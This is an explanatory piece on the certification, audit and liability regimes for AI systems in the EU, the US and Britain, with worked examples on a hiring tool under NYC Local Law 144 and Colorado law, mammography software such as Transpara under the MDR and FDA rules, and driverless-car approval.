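The AI Act requires notified bodies to have "appropriate" insurance but sets no minimum amount. Suppose a notified body certifies an emotion-recognition system that was trained, according to its technical file, on recordings of 40,000 speakers, but the developer's invoices show recordings of only 4,000. Under the French reasoning, a notified body that checked those invoices should have noticed the discrepancy. If it never looked at them, the claimant would need to point to some other warning sign, such as a series of complaints. The Act provides for periodic audits but does not require surprise visits. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires a surprise visit at least once every five years. For the highest-risk devices, it also requires notified bodies to check, where appropriate,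 that the quantities of materials match the number of finished devices.

When a notified body loses its designation, its properly issued certificates can remain valid for nine months if the authorities confirm there is no risk and another notified body takes over. This protects developers when a certifier fails, but it does not compensate people already harmed by a badly checked system.

If a notified body was acting for the AI Office, a claimant could sue it in a national court. The body might reply that it was acting for the European Commission, so the claim should be against the EU. Only the EU courts in Luxembourg can hear such a claim, and the claimant must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give individuals rights. *Paul* would be a serious obstacle, although the Commission has more responsibility when it approves a particular system than when it supervises a market.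 Nobody can say yet how the courts would divide responsibility between the Commission and the notified body.

California's SB 813, as posted on GovBuddy, requires the state agency to consider several factors before suspending or removing an IVO, including departures from appropriate standards, false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. One clause makes an audit "relevant" but not conclusive in claims against those who develop, modify or use AI. That clause does not settle whether anyone can sue the auditor. AB 1405, as reproduced by CalMatters, lets the public report a registered auditor's misconduct, but it contains no insurance requirement or immunity either.

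California courts can draw on older cases. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), an appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), however, the state's supreme court largely protected financial auditors from negligence claims by investors who were not their clients. An independent verification organization (IVO) whose public seal persuaded a family to buy a dangerous robot would therefore face a greater risk of liability than one whose report misled an investor. A claim against the state for choosing a bad IVO would probably fail, because California law generally gives public bodies immunity for discretionary licensing decisions.

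The penalties in the Illinois General Assembly's text of the act apply only to developers, not to auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the act creates no private right to sue. A claimant would therefore have to sue an auditor under ordinary negligence law, and causation would be difficult to prove. The audit does not have to test the model, and the developer may release a model without waiting for the result, so a court could easily conclude that a better audit would have changed nothing. The claim would be stronger if the auditor had seen evidence of a specific danger but left it out of the report, and if the developer would otherwise have acted on it.

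### Should certifiers be liable?

The main argument for holding assessors liable is that it gives them a financial reason to refuse certification to a client that pays them. An assessor is also better placed to find a fault than a patient or passenger, and its insurance may be the only money left to compensate victims if the developer goes bankrupt, as PIP did.

It is less certain how much liability improves the checking. TÜV did not compare PIP's purchases with its production, despite the risk of being sued. The pollution experiment in Gujarat does not settle the question, because it did not test liability.

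One argument against making certifiers liable is that the damages could far exceed the fee they earn from a client. At €3,000 each, 20,000 claimants would receive €60 million. Few assessors are qualified to assess AI, and insurers are already excluding some AI losses. Assessors facing unlimited claims might raise their fees beyond what small developers can pay, or refuse unfamiliar systems, even useful ones. The judges in *Marc Rich* took this worry seriously, while those in *Perrett* did not think it justified leaving an injured passenger without a claim. Refusing to certify a system may also be right if nobody knows how to test it.

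Ohio's legislature has considered a different approach in *H. B. No. 628*. As introduced, the bill would require the state to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had verified caused a material harm of the kind it was meant to prevent, although the state could first offer a chance to correct the problem. Courts would also presume that there was no liability for the injury, and the claimant could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the defendant's misconduct, such as misleading the verifier, had caused the injury. This combination looks wrong because a careful verifier with hundreds of clients could lose its licence over one accident, while the injured person could go without compensation.

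Liability for carelessness is a better rule, and the PIP case suggests how courts could apply it to AI. The French judges could see that the purchase records and production figures did not match, even without an agreed measure of a good implant. A court could similarly ask whether an AI assessor compared the model it tested with the model on sale, or followed up complaints, without deciding how much bias is acceptable. But an assessor can reduce its risk of liability under this rule by looking at fewer records, so regulators should specify a minimum set of checks, including some unannounced ones.

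Legislators could also cap what an assessor owes for each incident while the profession is small, as shipping law does for shipowners. A cap is fair to victims only if assessors can pay the capped amount, so it should come with compulsory insurance. California and Illinois do not require insurance, and many of the organisations skilled enough to assess frontier models are small non-profits that could not pay a large award without it.

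## Worked example: a hiring tool

Suppose a retailer with stores in New York, Denver and Milan buys software from a Californian vendor to score CVs and recommend the best-scoring applicants for interview. New York City requires an independent audit, but only for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. Colorado requires no audit, but from January 2027 the retailer will have to explain rejections to applicants. Under the EU's AI Act, the vendor itself will have to assess the tool from December 2027. Passing these checks does not protect the retailer from a discrimination claim if the tool unlawfully rejects older people, and the vendor may also have to pay.

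### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). An auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a direct or material financial interest in either. But the retailer or the vendor can choose the auditor and pay the fee. The city doesn't license auditors, so a statistician who knows nothing about hiring could qualify.

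The auditor takes records of past applicants and calculates each group's selection rate, which here is the share of its members the tool recommended. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get that group's impact ratio.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommended for interview | 200 | 120 |
| Selection rate | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Impact ratio | 0.20 / 0.20 = 1.00 | 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60 |

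Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. The tool would have had to recommend 160 women to reach 0.80. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the retailer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool. A rejected woman could then cite the figure in a lawsuit.

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The published summary gives the rates and ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, the source of the data and the date of the audit. An auditor with too few real records may use test data. Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144* explains that the summary must then give the reason and describe how the auditor obtained the data.

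### What the ratio leaves out

A ratio means little for a small group. If the tool had assessed 25 men and 25 women and recommended five men and three women, the ratio would still be 0.60, but recommending two more women would have made the rates equal. With 1,000 of each, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in a million. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that is less than 2% of the data, here fewer than 40 people, but the summary must still give that group's numbers.

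Pooling employers' data can hide a problem too. The retailer may rely on an audit that combines several employers' records, as long as it contributed its own. Suppose the vendor's other customers had 4,000 male and 4,000 female applicants, and the tool recommended 800 from each group. The pooled rates would be 0.20 for men and 0.184 for women, a ratio of 0.92. The retailer could publish that figure even though its own ratio was 0.60.

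If a tool produces only scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Women might score above the median as often as men but rarely reach the top tenth, so a retailer that interviews only the top tenth would interview few of them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also let an auditor exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if the summary discloses the exclusion.

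None of these figures measures validity, meaning whether high-scoring applicants do the job better. A tool that picked people at random would have a ratio near 1.00 for every large group but wouldn't select better workers. A low ratio also doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because US law may allow an employer to use a test that excludes more women than men if it measures something the job requires.

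The city also requires no calculation for age or disability. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 applicants are 40 or older, and the tool recommends 40 of them, compared with 280 of the 1,400 younger applicants. Their selection rates are about 0.07 and 0.20, so the impact ratio is 0.33, worse than the ratio for women. Disability is harder to test because employers often don't know which applicants are disabled, and a single ratio would combine people with very different conditions. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the choice of groups and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. Their company sells audit software, but the gaps are clear from the rules themselves.

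### Few employers publish an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the rest, since an employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover how it uses one.

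The retailer has a lot of room to conclude that the city's rule doesn't cover its tool. The rule applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. If the retailer says its recruiters weigh the score and the candidate's experience equally, it can treat itself as exempt. Outsiders can't see how recruiters weigh a score, and a company whose audit turned out badly has the most reason to decide it never needed one. The published audits are therefore likely to make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

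The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints. Complaints are also a poor way to find violations. Applicants often don't know a tool has screened them, according to an excerpt from the Comptroller's announcement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

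The city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, but each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of daily use could cost more than $500,000 if the city pursued every one. Better enforcement would not remove the employer's exemption. The city could narrow that exemption by extending the law to any score that a recruiter sees.

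### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado has chosen roughly that wider test. Its original AI act, passed in 2024, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it would also have required annual impact assessments, risk management programmes and reports of discrimination to the state's Attorney General.

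The act never took effect. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block it. The US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the act compelled and authorised discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Later that month a court suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. HR Dive (2026) reports that the order allowed xAI to renew its challenge after the state adopted new rules or a new law.

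Legislators replaced the act in May. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave that start date on 20 November. Under the new law, the vendor must give the retailer:

- the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the categories of data that went into training it, as far as the vendor knows them;
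- its known limitations and risks;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- notice of important updates.

The retailer must tell applicants about the tool before using it. Within 30 days of a rejection that the tool influenced, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain how to request details such as the tool's name, version and sources of data. The applicant can correct wrong information and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, but the retailer must offer reconsideration only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Both companies must keep records for three years, but neither has to test the tool for bias.

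The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November. As quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the rules presume that a score influenced a decision if the employer reviewed the score before or during the process. The retailer can try to rebut that presumption, but saying that recruiters gave the score little weight is not enough on its own.

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, provided the violation can be corrected and the company didn't act knowingly or repeatedly. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the office has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and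 intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this statement doesn't bind the office and gives businesses no firm basis for planning.

### The vendor's file in the EU

The AI Act treats the same tool as high-risk, but the vendor does the assessment itself under Annex VI. Annex IV lists what the technical file must contain.

| Part of the file | What the vendor of the CV tool would include |
|---|---|
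| Purpose | The jobs and applicants the tool is meant for, the current version and the instructions for employers |
| Design | How the tool turns a CV into a score, what it optimises for, and the reasons for those choices |
| Data | Where the training CVs came from, how the vendor selected and labelled them, and how it removed errors |
| Tests | Dated and signed reports, with measures of accuracy and possible discrimination |
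| Limits and oversight | Accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable errors, and how a recruiter can understand and override a score |
| Risks and changes | The risk management process, changes to the tool over its life, and any planned in advance |
| Compliance | The standards the vendor applied or its alternatives, the declaration of conformity, and the plan for monitoring after sale |

The file covers much more than a New York audit. It should include age, because EU law prohibits age discrimination in hiring. But the vendor chooses the measures and thresholds, and only authorities can demand the whole file. The public can read New York's ratios but can't read the reasoning behind the tool in either place, although the EU file records it. A rejected applicant in Milan may still have a right under Article 86 to have the retailer explain the tool's role in the decision.

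### When the vendor answers for rejecting older applicants

Suppose the low rate for applicants over 40 turns out to be unlawful. The retailer made the hiring decisions, so it is the obvious defendant. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, has tested whether applicants can also sue the vendor.

Derek Mobley says employers that used Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He and other applicants allege that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age, disability and sex. They rely mainly on disparate impact, the theory that a selection method can be illegal because it excludes people in a protected group at a much higher rate than others, even if nobody intended that.

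In July 2024 the court let Mobley argue that Workday, though not the employer, had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given its software part of the job of rejecting and recommending applicants. On that reasoning, the vendor of the retailer's CV tool could be liable, since its model sorts suitable applicants from unsuitable ones, but a company that sells spreadsheets would not be liable for a recruiter's formula.

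The court has since widened the case:

- In May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants with age claims to proceed together. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) says the group could include millions of people.
- In March 2026 it held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to HR Dive.
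- In June it let claims under California's discrimination law continue. Workday can be directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain. The court struck out a separate argument based on Workday's use of the tools to hire its own staff.
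- In July it refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the end of the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Workday asked the court on 10 November to break up the group of more than 15,000 people with age discrimination claims, and that a hearing is due on 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds, each person would have to sue separately, and few could afford a lawsuit over one rejected application. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

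Colorado's new law confirms that both companies can be liable under the state's discrimination laws and divides the damages by fault. If an applicant wins $100,000 and the court puts 70% of the fault on the retailer, the retailer owes $70,000 and the vendor $30,000. A contract that makes the retailer cover the vendor's share is void, though either company can buy insurance. The vendor owes nothing under this provision if the retailer used the tool for something the vendor had not intended or advertised, such as choosing whom to dismiss.

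In Milan, the applicant would probably sue the retailer under Italy's equality law. EU rules require the employer to disprove discrimination once the applicant has presented facts that suggest it. Those facts can be hard to obtain. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected applicant suspected discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin. The EU's Court of Justice held that applicants have no right to find out whom the employer hired or why, but if the employer refuses to disclose anything, a court can count that against it. The vendor is harder to sue because equality law applies mainly to employers and EU product liability law doesn't cover discrimination.

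### What a clean audit would change

| Place | Effect on using the tool | Effect on an age discrimination claim |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | The retailer may use it for a year, if it also publishes the summary and notifies applicants | Almost none, because the required audit doesn't cover age |
| Colorado | None; the law requires no audit | No automatic defence, but a good age test could reduce a company's share of the fault |
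| EU | None by itself; the vendor can add the audit to its file | No automatic defence, but a good age test could help the retailer to answer the applicant's evidence |

An audit that covered age would be more useful. Under US federal law, an employer can defend a disparate-impact age claim by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Under federal regulations, the employer's efforts to assess the effect on older workers are relevant to whether that factor was reasonable. A retailer that tested the tool's effect on older workers and fixed any problems it found would therefore have a better defence than one that never tested. If it found a ratio of 0.33 and did nothing, the audit could be used as evidence against it.

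Vendors have found a way to test without that risk. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in May 2026 the *Mobley* court let Workday keep its bias-testing data from the applicants because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had told the public that it tests for bias, but the court held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive this protection. Some confidentiality may encourage companies to look for faults, but a buyer should give no weight to a vendor's statement that it tests for bias unless the vendor will show the results.

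The court also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, so Workday didn't have to produce those records. The retailer can obtain its own records, and if they include applicants' ages, it can calculate the age ratio without waiting for the vendor.

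## Worked example: software that reads medical scans

Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) and scores each examination for the likelihood of cancer. ScreenPoint needs a certificate from a notified body to sell Transpara in the EU. Great Britain accepts the EU's certificate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the program because it was comparable to a product already on sale. None of these routes requires a randomised trial, although researchers have run one with Transpara. Patients can sue in all three places when such software misses their cancer, but US law would block most claims against the maker if the FDA had reviewed the software under its most demanding procedure.

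### The EU's device classes

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to III if the decision could lead to death or irreversible deterioration (BSI, *Medical device software*, 2023).

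The *Transpara* page on beudamed, an unofficial copy of the EU's device database, lists versions 1.7.3 and 1.7.4 in class IIb rather than class III, even though a missed breast cancer can kill. Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint, could defend the lower class by arguing that a radiologist also reads every image. Vara, a Berlin company, can't make that argument because its software can report clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist, yet The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* gives its class as IIb too. A hospital can therefore learn little from the class about how much the software does on its own.

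For class IIa and above, a notified body audits the maker's quality management system and examines technical files, including the clinical evidence. In classes IIa and IIb, it examines the files for only a sample of the maker's devices. A new clinical study is normally required only for class III and implantable devices, so the maker of a class IIb program can rely on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known.

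MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's group of national device regulators, explains that AI devices in class IIa or above also count as high-risk under the AI Act. From August 2028, the notified body will check them against the device rules and the AI Act in one assessment, under Article 43(3) of the Act. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* advises makers to add the AI material to their existing device file instead of keeping a separate one.

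### What the pending device reform would change

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. A notified body would still review Transpara, but the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to it directly. The Commission could write similar requirements into device law "where needed".

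Legislators rejected the same move when they negotiated the Digital Omnibus in 2026. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a paper from that dispute by the campaign group Health Action International, warned that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful obligations. The warning also applies to the new proposal, which allows the Commission to add AI requirements but does not oblige it to. Makers, for their part, fairly complain about having to prove the same thing under two laws. Legislators could address both concerns by delaying the move until the replacement requirements are in force.

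The European Commission also wants to let notified bodies audit remotely, visit some makers only every two years, and make unannounced visits only when they have a reason. The last change looks unwise because staff at PIP hid the evidence before auditors arrived.

Lawyers disagree about what the reform would do to Rule 11. Gleiss Lutz expects class I, which needs no notified body, to become the usual class for software, while Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* expects almost all software to stay in class IIa or above. For breast screening, the reform text given in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a paper from the imaging industry's trade association, COCIR, supports the second view. Software that "informs" care in a serious or critical situation would be in class IIa, and software that "drives" care in a critical one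 would be in class IIb. A maker could therefore lower its software's class by saying that it informs care rather than drives it. COCIR would instead ask whether a health professional reviews the output, which is easier to check and would distinguish Vara's product from Transpara.

Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text before the reform can become law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. Several governments backed a single set of rules for AI devices in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

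### Three routes through the FDA

Breast imaging has produced an example of each main US route.

| Route | When a company uses it | What it must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A comparable device is already legally on sale | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective; any new technology raises no different safety questions | Transpara |
| De Novo classification | The device has no comparable predecessor, but its risk is low or moderate | Its probable benefits outweigh its risks, under controls that the FDA writes for that type of device | Clairity Breast (2025), which predicts a woman's five-year cancer risk from a mammogram |
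| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Scientific evidence, normally from clinical studies, gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | ImageChecker (1998), an early program that marked suspicious areas |

A De Novo decision creates a category, and later manufacturers can use 510(k) by comparing their products with the first one. The FDA can also move an established type of device to a less demanding route, as it did in 2020 for programs like ImageChecker.

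The FDA "clears" a device through 510(k) and "approves" one through premarket approval, and the difference can decide a lawsuit. People often call all these products "FDA-approved" regardless of the route, as in the title of DenseBreast-info's *FDA-Approved AI Tools for Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), which includes Transpara.

FDA rules require software of Transpara's type to be tested both on its own and for whether it helps people read images better. The test set must include enough cases from important patient groups and types of scanner to estimate performance in each. The rules set no minimum sensitivity (the share of cancers found) for any group.

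### Updates agreed in advance

Retraining a model can change its performance enough to require a new FDA application. Since December 2022, US law has let a maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the original device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will retrain and test the model, and it assesses the benefits and risks. The maker then doesn't need another application to release an update that follows the plan. If an update falls outside the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker has to apply again.

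Much depends on which results the plan requires. Suppose it requires only that the updated model find at least as many cancers as the old one. The figures below are for 1,000 cancers and are invented.

| | Old version finds | Updated version finds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cancers in women with extremely dense breasts | 70 | 55 |
| 900 cancers in other women | 735 | 750 |
| Total | 805 | 805 |

The update passes, although it misses 15 more cancers in women with dense breasts, whose tumours are already harder to see. A better plan would set a minimum level of performance for each important group and stop the release if results for any group fell below it.

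In the EU, a maker must get its notified body's approval for significant changes to a certified device. The Commission's reform would let the maker and the notified body agree on a plan for changes beforehand. Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published principles for such plans with its US and Canadian counterparts in 2023.

### The British route

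British device law still follows the EU's older directives. A maker can have a UK approved body check its product and then apply the UKCA mark, or rely on its CE mark. Great Britain accepts devices certified under the MDR until 30 June 2030, and the MHRA has proposed making this acceptance indefinite. On either route, the maker registers the device with the MHRA, and a foreign company also appoints a representative in the UK. Northern Ireland applies the MDR.

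The older law can put the same product in a lower class. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technology, lists Transpara 1.6.0 in its *Regulatory information* as class IIa under the EU directive, one class below the later versions. Some makers seek both marks. The South Korean company Lunit has them for its mammography software, according to Medical Device Network.

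FDA clearance alone does not generally allow a maker to sell software in Britain. The MHRA has planned a route that relies on approvals from the United States, Canada and Australia, but makers should check that the route is open and covers their type of software. Permission to sell doesn't mean that the NHS will use the product. In February 2025 the government announced a trial with almost 700,000 women to test whether AI could let one radiologist do work that now takes two.

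### What the Swedish trial found

The strongest evidence on Transpara comes from a Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, radiologists saw Transpara's marks and scores, and two radiologists read a mammogram only if its score was high.

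Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Of 1,000 cancers, found at screening | 805 | 738 |
| Of 1,000 cancers, diagnosed between screenings | 195 | 262 |
| Of 1,000 women without cancer, called back unnecessarily | 15 | 15 |
| Cancers found at screening per 100,000 women | About 640 | About 500 |
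| Cancers diagnosed between screenings per 100,000 women | 155 | 176 |

Per 100,000 women, radiologists with AI found about 140 more cancers at screening, but only 21 fewer appeared before the next screening. This 12% fall was not statistically significant. The first row therefore does not mean that AI spared 67 women in every 1,000 a later diagnosis. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers, some of which might have been left safely until the next screening or never caused harm.

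The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more optimistic, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That suggests a benefit. Results from later screening rounds would be more convincing, because fewer dangerous cancers should turn up in those rounds if AI found them early. The trial does give good evidence that a hospital can cut radiologists' reading work, by 44% here, without finding fewer cancers.

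The benefit also appeared in women with extremely dense breasts. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) of 71.1% with AI and 60% without it. These women were a small part of the trial, so the figures are less certain than the overall result.

Approval is usually based on much less evidence. In a typical reader study, radiologists read the same stored images with and without the software. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, cites one in which AI raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. These percentages aren't comparable with Sweden's, because reader studies use a far higher share of cancers and difficult cases than a clinic sees. A reader study can show that software helps a radiologist read images, but not what happens when a hospital removes the second radiologist.

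The Swedish trial used Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but did no better on cancers that appeared between screenings. The *Transpara* entry in AccessGUDID, the US device register, gives the version only as "2.Y.Z", so a hospital has to ask its supplier which release it is running.

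Performance can also drift without any change to the software, for example when a clinic buys new scanners or serves a different population. Vara's product tracks changes in equipment and daily performance at each site, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. This monitoring can catch a sudden change in scores within days, but missed cancers may take a year or two to appear.

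### When an update misses cancers

Suppose the maker releases the update described above. A woman with extremely dense breasts goes for screening, the software marks nothing, and the radiologist clears her. A year later, doctors find a large tumour.

In her group, the old version missed 30 of every 100 cancers and the new one misses 45, so the old version might have missed hers too. To support her claim against the maker, her lawyers should ask for both versions to be run on her stored mammogram. If only the old one marks the tumour, she has strong evidence against the update. She must still show that the radiologist would have acted on the mark and that earlier treatment would have made a difference. In the EU, courts can presume a defect or causal link in some circumstances.

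The hospital may be negligent if it used the software against its instructions or ignored a warning about dense breasts. If the hospital replaced a second radiologist with AI, it could cite the Swedish trial, but that would be a weak defence if it used a different product or a version the trial didn't test. A radiologist who misses a tumour that a careful colleague would have seen isn't excused because the software failed to flag it. In England, the patient would normally sue the NHS trust, which is responsible for its employees' negligence. In Sweden, patient insurance can cover an avoidable diagnostic injury without proof of negligence.

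### When federal approval blocks a claim

In the United States, the claim against the maker also depends on how the product reached the market. A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from, or add to, federal ones. A court award counts as a state requirement because it holds the maker liable for not using a different design or warning.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and the maker could not change its design or label in ways that affected safety without the agency's permission. The Supreme Court held that federal medical device law barred the Riegels' claims that the catheter was badly designed, made and labelled. It reasoned that the FDA weighs a device's benefits for all patients, whereas a jury sees only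 the patient who was injured. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and had not meant to take away their right to sue.

*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) had the opposite result. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the device through 510(k), and the Supreme Court let her claims proceed because the FDA had reviewed whether the pacemaker was equivalent to an older device, not whether it was safe. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval.

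Most scan-reading software enters the market through 510(k), so the woman could probably rely on *Lohr* to sue its maker. But a detailed federal rule for one type of device can still block a conflicting state claim, as an appeal court held for tampon warnings in 1997. A software maker might argue that the FDA's testing rules have the same effect. The law is less settled after a De Novo decision, because the FDA does examine that device's own safety.

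If the program had premarket approval, the woman would need to show that the maker broke a federal requirement and that state law imposed the same duty. She might succeed if the update failed a test in the FDA-approved plan and the maker released it anyway. But if the plan required only the total of 805, the maker followed it. A state-law duty to test women with dense breasts separately would then add to the federal requirements, and *Riegel* would probably block her claim. The Court's reasoning is weak here, because the FDA would have weighed the plan but never seen the updated model's results.

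A woman in Germany could make that argument even if a notified body had approved the update. Under EU law, the court can consider the approval as evidence, but the approval does not bar the claim.

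## Worked example: a driverless car

A self-driving taxi operating in San Francisco would need different permission to operate in Hamburg or London. In the United States, the maker certifies its own vehicle and the state decides whether it may run without a driver. In the EU, a public authority must approve the type of vehicle before sale. Under a new law, Britain will authorise self-driving vehicles and name a company responsible for how each one drives. If the taxi injures a pedestrian in Germany, an insurer pays without proof that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. Britain has a similar rule for the vehicles it authorises, while a pedestrian in California has to prove fault or a defect.

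### Three ways onto the road

US carmakers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards for brakes, airbags and other equipment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before they are sold, but it investigates defects and can order recalls. No federal standard covers how well software drives. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes a bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, that would create federal safety standards for automated vehicles. For now, each state decides whether to allow driverless cars on its roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for the vehicles, and a separate commission regulates the taxi service.

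In the EU, the maker applies to the approval authority of one member state, and the resulting type approval is valid in all of them. EU rules have covered fully automated vehicles since 2022, but a maker can sell only 1,500 cars of each type a year under them. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would relax this limit. The AI Act leaves these requirements to vehicle law. Type approval doesn't determine where a car may drive. Under a 2021 German law, the federal motor transport authority issues an operating permit, a regional authority approves the area, and a human "technical supervisor" must be able to remotely switch off the car's driving system.

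Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle that can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. Each authorisation names an "authorised self-driving entity", probably the maker or the software developer, which must ensure that the vehicle keeps meeting that standard. If nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

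A United Nations rule in force since 2021 covers only systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver stays ready to take over. In January 2026 a UN working group agreed on a draft rule for automated driving in general and sent it to the UN's vehicle-rules forum for a vote in June. If the forum adopts it then, the rule could take effect in early 2027. The draft has one version for countries that use type approval and another for those that use self-certification, so both groups could use the same tests.

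| | United States | EU, with Germany as the example | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | The maker certifies the vehicle | An authority approves the type | Type approval, plus authorisation as self-driving |
| Permission to run without a driver | State permits, where the state requires them | A federal operating permit and a regionally approved area | Authorisation, and a licensed operator if nobody in the car can take over |
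| Control afterwards | NHTSA can order a recall; a state can restrict its permit | Authorities can require repairs or withdraw approval | The transport secretary can restrict, suspend or withdraw authorisation |
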